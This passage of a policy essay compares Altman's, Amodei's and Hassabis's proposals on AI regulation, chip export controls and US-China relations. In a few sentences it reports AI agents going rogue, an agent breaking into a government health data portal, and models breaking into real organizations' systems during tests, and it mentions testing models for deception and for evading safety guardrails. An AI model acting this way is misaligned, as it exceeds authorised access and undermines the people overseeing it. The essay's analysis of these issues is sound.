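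The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, labs would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceived people or tried to get around its safety guardrails. They would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write their own secret ones, so that labs could not train models to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, Frontier-class models would have to pass the tests before companies could deploy them in the United States. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could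 coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

The second stage amounts to a licence. Altman had rejected European-style prior approval in 2025, but he called this "a thoughtful proposal", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. Amodei also wanted a regulator, but one that gave the government more of the authority.

The Next Web questioned whether a body funded by the labs could police them. FINRA is not a very reassuring precedent, because it has more than 3,000 member firms and can risk angering any one of them. Perhaps half a dozen labs would fund the AI body, and at first they could stop sending it their models. A compulsory fee set by law would help, as would the independent majority on the board.

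The 30-day review also comes late. Hassabis worried about keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves, but a lab can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and the review would not catch that. To coordinate a slowdown, the body would need to know what was happening inside the labs, and Hassabis did not say how it would find out.

It is also unclear how the body would bind China. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive was access to the American market. That is not a strong incentive for a Chinese lab that sells mostly at home, and if the lab publishes its weights, Americans can download them anyway. ITPro also noted that China had called for a global AI organization open to every country instead of one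 led by the United States. A slowdown that bound only American labs would fail the test Hassabis had set at Davos.

He would presumably reply that somebody has to start. Most of the frontier labs are American, and a country that has working tests can offer them to others. He described the body as a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and hoped it would lead to a global consensus. He also treated the geopolitical race as a danger in itself, and did not ask for military superiority or limits on chip sales to China. This still set him apart from Amodei and from Altman's op-ed.

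However, little is left of the institutions he had proposed in 2025. The framework calls for "bringing the best minds together" but contains no shared laboratory. It replaces international inspectors with American testers, and the political body with a hope that governments will agree. The plan now looks more like ICANN, which took 18 years to become independent of the American government, while Hassabis thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away".

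## What each argument asked of the state

By September 2026 Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI were all asking for binding American rules on the most powerful AI models. They had agreed on much less in 2024 and 2025. The table shows what each lab head, or his company, asked governments to do in those two years.

| Job of the state | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and financier | Speed up power plants and data centers, with tax credits and loans for the supply chain. | Add electricity so that data centers stay in the United States and allied countries. | Pay, presumably, for a share of a joint research center. |
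| Customer | Buy AI for federal agencies and help create data centers for classified work. | Adopt the best American models quickly, above all for defense and intelligence. | No particular request, though he defended Google's work on national security. |
| Protector of secrets and supply chains | Help companies guard their models, and set clear export rules. | Keep chips and chipmaking tools from China, and help companies catch spies. | No particular request. |
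| Regulator | Offer voluntary testing, and shield companies that take part from state laws. | Test models for national security risks, and make companies disclose their safety practices. | Agree with other countries on standards for building and using AI. |
| Negotiator with rivals | Talk to China while leading a coalition of democracies. | Seek narrow safety agreements with China and otherwise stay ahead of it. | Set up a research center, an inspectorate and a UN-style body with other countries. |
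| Owner | Own data centers if it wishes, but not the AI companies. | No role as owner. | Share in a joint center, whose ownership he left open. |

### Electricity, chips and inspectors

Altman's argument asked the state to help build AI infrastructure and promote the industry. In October 2025, Lehane (2025) asked the White House science office to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, because China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. He wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. The credit was worth 35 percent of the investment, so a $10 billion data center might earn its owner up to $3.5 billion. He also proposed a national stockpile of copper and rare earths, and grants, loans and loan guarantees for companies that make transformers and other scarce parts. Under another proposal, "Classified Stargate",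 private investors would help build data centers for secret government work.

Amodei also wanted electricity, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry would need about 50 more gigawatts by 2027. He wanted the data centers in the United States or allied countries, because a country with "divided loyalties" could seize them and side with China. But he mostly wanted the government to keep technology from rivals and protect the industry from theft. He called export controls the most important policy for American national security in any field. He also asked for help against spies, since an algorithmic secret worth $100 million may be only a few lines of code, short enough for an employee to memorize.

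Altman and Amodei differed most over countries that were neither allies nor enemies. Altman wanted them to become customers. In June 2026, Amodei criticized people who treated AI as a trade policy issue and wanted to spread American technology around the world. He thought AI would reshape geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons had. Anthropic had been more accommodating six months earlier. Chhabra (2025), a former government official who had become Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the Trump administration had "wisely advocated" spreading American chips and models abroad, as long as China's data centers overseas did not get the chips.

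Hassabis's request was the largest of the three and the least detailed. He asked governments to give up some freedom of action to a shared body. Once a government had admitted foreign inspectors or sent its best researchers to a joint laboratory, that decision would be harder to reverse than a power plant subsidy or a chip export ban. Washington could also grant most of Altman's and Amodei's requests alone, while Hassabis needed Beijing to agree.

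Amodei supported talks with China but doubted that they would slow either side. He saw some chance of limited measures against AI systems that act against human interests, and thought strong evidence of that danger would make more cooperation possible. OpenAI seemed to be losing interest in the international institutions described in Altman's op-ed. In his October letter, Lehane wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, to guard against "burdensome international regulations".

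### Who would own AGI

None of the three asked a government to take over AI companies or to build AGI by itself, though Altman came closest. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance data centers, then withdrew the word (The National, 2025). Altman responded that governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves and keep the profits, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). Under this plan, governments would own the buildings and chips but not the models.

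A few months later, Altman went further. He wrote on X that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He made the remark in passing during a question-and-answer session, and OpenAI's 2025 policy papers had proposed nothing similar.

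A CERN for AGI would presumably have belonged to its member states, though Hassabis never said who would own the model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's economic proposals of June 2026 included AI sovereign wealth funds as one option if unemployment rose above its historic highs. These funds would be a more limited form of public ownership, since they could give the public a share of the profits without any say over the models.

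If AGI is as decisive as the three men thought, it is hard to see why a government would leave it under a company's control for long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research and 10 million on intelligence. Amodei mentioned the East India Company as a business that had acquired some of the qualities of a state. The British Parliament began to regulate that company in 1773 but did not take over its territories and army until 1858, after a huge rebellion in India.

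Amodei also thought AI might soon become less like aircraft and more like the material for nuclear weapons, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing. The US Congress set a precedent for such material in 1946, when it made the government the sole owner. Companies could not own any until 1964. Amodei did not suggest anything similar for AI.

He had a good reason not to, since he worried that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. If the government owned the models, no company could refuse its orders. He preferred checks on both. For example, a court or legal panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and AI companies would divide power internally more than most businesses do. Anthropic already had an independent trust meant to hold it to its mission, but nobody knows whether the trust could resist pressure from investors and the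 government at the same time.

Altman put more faith in elected governments. He wrote that he was "terrified" of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, though also of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor contrasted this with Anthropic, which seemed to see a moral duty to check the government when they conflicted. Altman is right that voters cannot remove a chief executive, but they also have little control over a Pentagon contract. A government can also take control of a model without owning it. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted version of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Private ownership may therefore be a weaker check on the state than Amodei hoped.

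### A larger role for the regulator

In 2024 and 2025 Altman asked the government to do much more building than regulating. GZERO Media thought his 2024 op-ed implied that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety, and compared it to burdening the aerospace industry with state rules during the Space Race. Two months later Lehane urged the White House to work with Congress to shield companies that volunteered for federal testing from state laws on frontier safety, an idea from OpenAI's January blueprint.

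Anthropic did not ask for binding tests in 2025 either. It supported laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei later explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, though that was easier to change than a law.

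By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that frontier models could enable cyberattacks on banks and other critical infrastructure. He proposed rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Independent experts would test every model above a threshold of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The experts could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. The government could then block the model's release or have it withdrawn, but only because of one of these four dangers. Without that limit, officials could use the power to punish a company for its politics.

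Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder, the rules would apply only to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the regulator about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system of ratings and assignments would be designed to keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Congress could override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

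This system is much stronger than the voluntary testing OpenAI had wanted, but by Amodei's own forecast it could come too late. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act and that powerful AI might be only a year or two away. On that schedule, AI could become more like nuclear material than aircraft before the aviation-style rules took effect. Neither a power over releases nor the review Hassabis proposed a month later would do much about a model that gets out of control inside the lab.

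OpenAI moved in the same direction. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), also from June, proposed a national framework that drew on safety laws states had passed. OpenAI said that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue and that the company was worried AI could accelerate its own development.

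Lehane wanted common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents, but only for the handful of well-funded labs that develop the most capable systems. He endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He hoped that states would agree on similar safeguards, which Congress could later adopt nationally. He also wanted governments to establish when development should slow or stop. But he did not say who could order a company to stop, whereas Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases. If only the company can decide, the most important part of Lehane's plan is still voluntary.

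In 2025 Lehane argued that state rules would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. In 2026 he used the same goal of American leadership to argue for strong safeguards, saying that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it. Both arguments may be right about different rules. But if the goal of leading China can justify either lighter or heavier rules, it does not determine how strict they should be. That depends on how dangerous the models are and how long the tests would take, and Lehane did not estimate the delay.

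### What suited each company

An obvious objection is that each man asked for what his company needed. OpenAI stood to gain from help with data centers and electricity, and Anthropic from limits on its Chinese competitors. Hassabis asked for little public money, but Google could pay for data centers from its advertising profits and designed its own AI chips. His international proposals also would not require Google to give anything up until governments agreed.

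The objection fits OpenAI's requests for infrastructure best. In November 2025 Altman expected annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion by the end of the year, while OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, according to Free Malaysia Today. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the expected revenue. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported this denial alongside the company's recent request for federal incentives. Strictly, the two are compatible, because Lehane had asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers but a tax credit for data centers. The credit would still have passed part of the cost of OpenAI's plans to taxpayers.

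A company can also gain from regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its aim. Large companies can afford rules that their smaller competitors cannot. If complying with Anthropic's framework cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.04 percent for one with $50 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to exempt small developers, so their rules would not stop anyone from founding an AI company, but they might make it harder to catch up with the leaders.

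Holding back Chinese models, as Amodei wanted, would also help Anthropic commercially. In July 2026, according to Axios, he called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques (training a model to imitate a better one) that were helping China develop powerful open-weight models. A free Chinese model nearly as good as Claude may be a security risk, but it also makes Claude harder to sell. Amodei did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models, although a ban would have helped Anthropic's business even more.

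Subsidies, export controls and regulation can all help a company, so showing that a proposal would have helped the man who made it proves little. It is more useful to look at what the companies did when following their principles would cost them money.

OpenAI's data center deal in the United Arab Emirates brought the company capital and customers, so it was not a test of this kind. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs OpenAI's partner there, the technology company G42. According to a report by minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee, he also owns and controls the investment firm MGX, which had been one of the first investors in Stargate. Washington had backed the deal, and Altman could defend it by arguing that the United States gains influence when other countries use its technology. The deal is harder to defend as democratic, because he was helping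 to build a large data center for the kind of government he had warned about in 2024. A host government could also seize such a data center, as Amodei had feared.

In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's employees that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* reports that he expected this to enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it would be difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. The American Bazaar adds that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive, although it had previously turned down Saudi money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

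The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The contradiction is only partial, because taking a government's money does not give it chips or model weights. But a company that may need the same investors again next year has a reason not to offend them. Amodei wrote the memo for his colleagues, so it is probably better evidence of his thinking than his essays, though he must have known it could leak. The memo suggests he took the principle seriously but would not let it put Anthropic behind its competitors.

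Two months later Anthropic barred companies with majority-Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they operated. Amodei later said this cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. Chhabra told senators that no other frontier company had such a rule. She also accused Chinese labs of using distillation to extract trade secrets from American models, and the ban makes Claude harder to copy for labs that can no longer buy access. It probably also helped Anthropic argue in Washington for tighter export controls. But these benefits were uncertain, and few companies would turn away that much business for them.

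Such decisions show roughly how much business a company will give up for a principle. Anthropic would give up some Chinese-owned customers over its objections to authoritarian states, but not the chance of investment from the Gulf. Its motive is unclear, because a company that markets itself as responsible might give up the same customers out of conviction or to protect its reputation. The decisions are also weaker evidence about Amodei or Altman than about their companies, since a chief executive has to satisfy investors and employees. Amodei may also be sincere but wrong about China, and Altman may be right about power plants even if he was mainly thinking of OpenAI. Sincerity matters more when a government has to rely on a company's promises, as it would have under the voluntary testing that OpenAI wanted in 2025.

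## Whether China was racing for AGI and would accept limits

Altman and Amodei assumed that China wanted a decisive lead in AI and would use it. Hassabis's proposals depended on China being willing to agree to shared standards and eventually send scientists to a joint laboratory. None of them offered much evidence about what the Chinese government was trying to do.

People often treat three claims about China as one: that it wants to lead the world in AI, that its government is trying to build AGI, and that it would use AGI to dominate other countries. A government could try to lead by putting today's AI into every factory, without caring much about AGI. It could also try to build AGI because it feared that others would dominate it.

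### Plans and ambitions

The first claim is well supported. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 reach a world-leading level and become the world's "primary" center of AI innovation. The Chinese word *zhuyao* can also mean "major", which would leave room for other centers, but on either reading the goal was to lead. American governments have had the same ambition for the United States, though, and it is normal for a large country to want to lead in an important industry.

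Altman's quotation from Putin is much weaker evidence, because Putin was not talking about China. He was speaking to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017. Just before the line about ruling the world, he said that AI brought enormous opportunities but also threats that were hard to predict. Just after it, he said that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. That promise was easy to make because Russia was not in the lead, and few of its neighbors would rely on it now. But in context the remark was partly a warning against monopoly.

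The second claim, that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI specifically, is harder to support. The "AI Plus" program, which the State Council launched in August 2025, is mostly about adoption. Officials wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. They listed science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government among the areas to transform, but set no target for building AGI. They probably did not expect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027, since they would likely have chosen different goals for that year if they had.

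Parts of the Chinese state are interested in AGI, but this is a long way from a national project with a deadline. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", however, and the Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. The city of Beijing has also supported an institute for AGI since 2020.

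Chinese companies were much more explicit about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was his company's primary goal. So at least some Chinese companies were racing. But a company's stated aim isn't evidence of a government program. OpenAI also stated its aim of building AGI in its charter, and the US government had no AGI program in 2024.

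Spending gives a rough check on these statements. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Stargate's backers announced $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The gap may reflect the chip controls as much as any lack of interest, since the controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy for their data centers.

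A better test is whether Chinese companies buy the chips they are allowed to buy. In November 2026 the most advanced chip they could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American policy, and Chinese companies may have been smuggling or renting better chips. But if Beijing believed that AGI would settle the balance of power within a year or two, it would be strange to leave good chips unbought. The low orders suggest instead that Beijing expects a long contest and does not want to depend on a supplier that can cut it off.

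### Military AI

The third claim is about what China would do with AGI. The Chinese armed forces are buying AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and civilian universities among the winners. According to the Cairo Review, however, the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Both may be right, because the military can download and use a publicly available model without any connection to the company that built it. In 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders that specified DeepSeek.

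The Chinese army wants fairly ordinary things from AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the army hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The American military wants that too. These purchases show that China wants to win any war it fights, but they don't show that it plans to dominate the world with AGI.

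The country's conduct abroad is more relevant. China claims Taiwan, has never ruled out taking it by force, and has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. It can pursue both aims without AGI, though a large military advantage might tempt it to move sooner. Amodei's evidence was mostly about China's treatment of its own people, above all the Uyghurs. That treatment is a very good reason to fear for anyone living under the Chinese government, but a government can be brutal at home and cautious abroad, and democracies have also started wars.

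Amodei could answer that intentions can change faster than capabilities. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to send Americans to the Moon. The United States took eight years to get there. If an American model did something spectacular, China's leaders could decide just as quickly that they wanted AGI, and their chances of building it would depend on how many chips and engineers they already had. So the AI Plus program is only weak evidence of what China will want in 2028.

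This is a sound reason to watch capabilities and take some precautions. But it applies equally to the United States, and Chinese planners have no more reason to trust an American promise to share the benefits of AI. Kennedy was also reacting to what his rival had done. If China's intentions depend on what the United States does, American policy could help push China into the race that Altman and Amodei feared.

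### The race as a dangerous fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing towards AGI and warned that American talk of a race could produce one. Paul Triolo, who wrote the Cairo Review essay, thinks it was already doing so. Triolo consults on China and technology policy, so he has clients with a stake in the question, much as Amodei has investors with one.

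Triolo mainly worries that as companies approach AGI, neither government will know exactly how close the other is, and each may believe that whoever gets there first will have a decisive advantage. He thinks one of them might then attack the other's data centers, by hacking or with weapons. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where the most advanced American AI chips are made, if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that American companies were about to reach AGI.

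The critics seem to be right that in 2025 American executives spoke of China's government as a rival for AGI with much more confidence than the evidence justified. The lack of public evidence can't rule out a secret program, but one on the scale Amodei described would need millions of chips and several power stations, which would be hard to hide. Still, "fiction" is too strong a word for the competition between companies, which was real, and Chinese officials already thought AI was important, regardless of what Americans said.

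### When restraint is stable

Amodei described his coalition's military superiority as a way to defend democracy, but said little about how it would look to the Chinese government. When steps one country considers defensive look threatening to another, the result is a security dilemma, which can lead both to race even if neither wants to. As an example, suppose that the United States and China can each race for AGI or hold back, and that the outcomes have the following values, with the American value first.

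| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a country that races alone gets a lead, but hurrying makes an accident more likely, so its payoff is 2 instead of the 3 it would get under mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone drops from 1 to 0.

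Which of these happens depends on trust. If Washington puts the probability that China will hold back at q, holding back is worth 3q to Washington and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice for Washington if q is more than one half.

If the country left behind can expect to be dominated, its outcome is −5 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3q − 5(1 − q), and it is the better choice only if q is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. Each country now needs far more trust in the other before it holds back, even though neither has become more aggressive. How Amodei's "eternal 1991" sounds in China therefore matters, because the more complete the victory he promises democracies, the more China has to fear from coming second.

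If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and mutual restraint collapses even if both sides begin with perfect trust. Inspection can restore it. Suppose that a country that cheats is caught with probability d, early enough for the other to catch up, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if d is above one third. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to catch every violation, but they would have to work quickly, and recursive self-improvement could leave them very little time.

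The disagreement between Amodei and his critics is therefore only partly about China. Tegmark, who expected the winner to lose control of its AI, would put the value of racing alone well below 3, while anyone who believes a lead can be both decisive and safe would put it above 3. Chip controls make it harder for China to race, but they also give it reason to think that the United States is racing.

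### What China has signed

China has been willing to sign general statements about AI. In November 2023 it joined the United States, Britain and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, it signed the final declaration along with about 60 others, while the United States and Britain refused. Signing it conceded little, since critics had already complained, according to Axios, that it contained no enforceable commitments. Britain said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

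Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to move faster on AI's security risks and the economic disruption it could cause, and to make sure that democracies kept the lead. China could support the first two aims but hardly the third. In Paris, Triolo attended a closed meeting where China presented its own network of AI safety organizations. He describes their work on testing models as advanced.

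In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries. The proposal would have given China much the same central position Altman wanted for the United States. But Li did not propose inspectors for advanced labs or any limit on what they could build, so his proposal is little evidence that China would accept either.

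China's record on accepting limits on AI in weapons is mixed. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed principles for military AI, but China declined. Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

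China has gone further at home, where companies have had to pass a security assessment since August 2023 before offering a chatbot to the public. Altman told senators that this kind of prior approval would be disastrous for the United States. The Chinese government uses the assessment mainly to control political content, but it could add tests for biological weapons or loss of control without creating a new system.

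### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

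The two governments described the agreement a little differently. The White House called AI "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese spokesman also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

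The incident channel could be useful. Australia had recently said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington would have to know about the incident and tell the truth about it. Triolo pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

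Chinese commentators had similar questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, called for the November talks to define a serious risk, settle what each side had to report and how quickly, and set consequences for failing to report. This is more demanding than anything Bessent proposed in public, though a commentary does not commit the Chinese government.

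Even a good communication channel between the two countries would not limit what either one builds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this made cooperation harder.

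On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi urged both countries to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stayed under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

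The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This covers much more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons but is much weaker. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that VOA found it in no written statement from the talks and that neither government had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer plans the operation or merely that he approves a machine's plan. Liao worried about the second, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

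It is less clear whether officials held the AI dialogue that the leaders had agreed on in September, which was separate from the leaders' own discussion of AI in Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an op-ed by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as due that month and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. There is no confirmation that officials met on the 27th or agreed on anything.

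China has agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but not to limit AI development. This does not show whether it would refuse limits, because the United States has not offered to accept them either. In Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. On this record, Hassabis's hope for shared minimum standards looks barely realistic, and his idea of a joint laboratory looks unrealistic.

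### Amodei's call to slow down

About two weeks before the September summit, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and set out three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside their labs, they would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

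This sounds very different from January, when Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. But the first two steps fit the safety buffer he had already wanted. The companies might need the government's permission to coordinate, since American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

The larger change is in Amodei's position on global cooperation, though in January he already thought that strong evidence of danger might make more of it possible. By September, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. He may have kept the same view of China and changed his mind about how strong the evidence was. In the example above, more danger helps cooperation by making racing alone less attractive. But it does not make cheating easier to detect, and his main objection in January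 was that nobody could enforce an agreement.

Amodei's support for chip controls also makes the third step harder. If the United States denies China chips and then asks everyone to slow down, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect it of trying to keep China in second place. Amodei could answer that the controls give Beijing a reason to negotiate. That may be true, but only if Washington will loosen them in return for limits it can verify, and in November it was tightening them.

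## Whether a lead in AI can be kept and turned into power

Amodei's case for chip controls, and much of Altman's case for American leadership, depends on more chips producing better models, better models producing a lasting lead, and that lead producing military and political power. By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about the chips, some about the lead, and very little about military power. On that last point, people on all sides were mostly reasoning from history.

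### Chips that Beijing turned away

According to The Cairo Review, the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, as Amodei had wanted, but reversed the ban that summer. On 2 December Chhabra urged senators to keep the much more powerful H200 from China as well, and said people would come to see looser controls as a mistake as big as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Later that month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

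In January 2026, the Commerce Department set the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exporters could ship China at most half as many as they shipped to American customers. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push to make its own chips by letting it buy ones a generation behind the best. Amodei thought China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States sold it, so sales would only help it through the years before its own chips were ready.

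Few of the H200s that Washington approved for sale to China arrived. By May it had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government was reportedly worried that someone might tamper with the chips in transit through the United States. That summer ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports, but Beijing reviewed every purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong.

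In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Running them all would take about 750 megawatts, more than the 581-megawatt total capacity of Hong Kong's data centers. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

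Bessent had said orders were low because China wanted to develop its own chips. The government did want that, but Chinese companies wanted the H200 badly. By the end of October, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia cards that the export rules allow.

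Beijing's refusal supports Amodei's view that selling chips to China would not make it dependent on them. It also means his other prediction, that sales would give Chinese AI a "giant boost", has not been properly tested.

### Chips that got through

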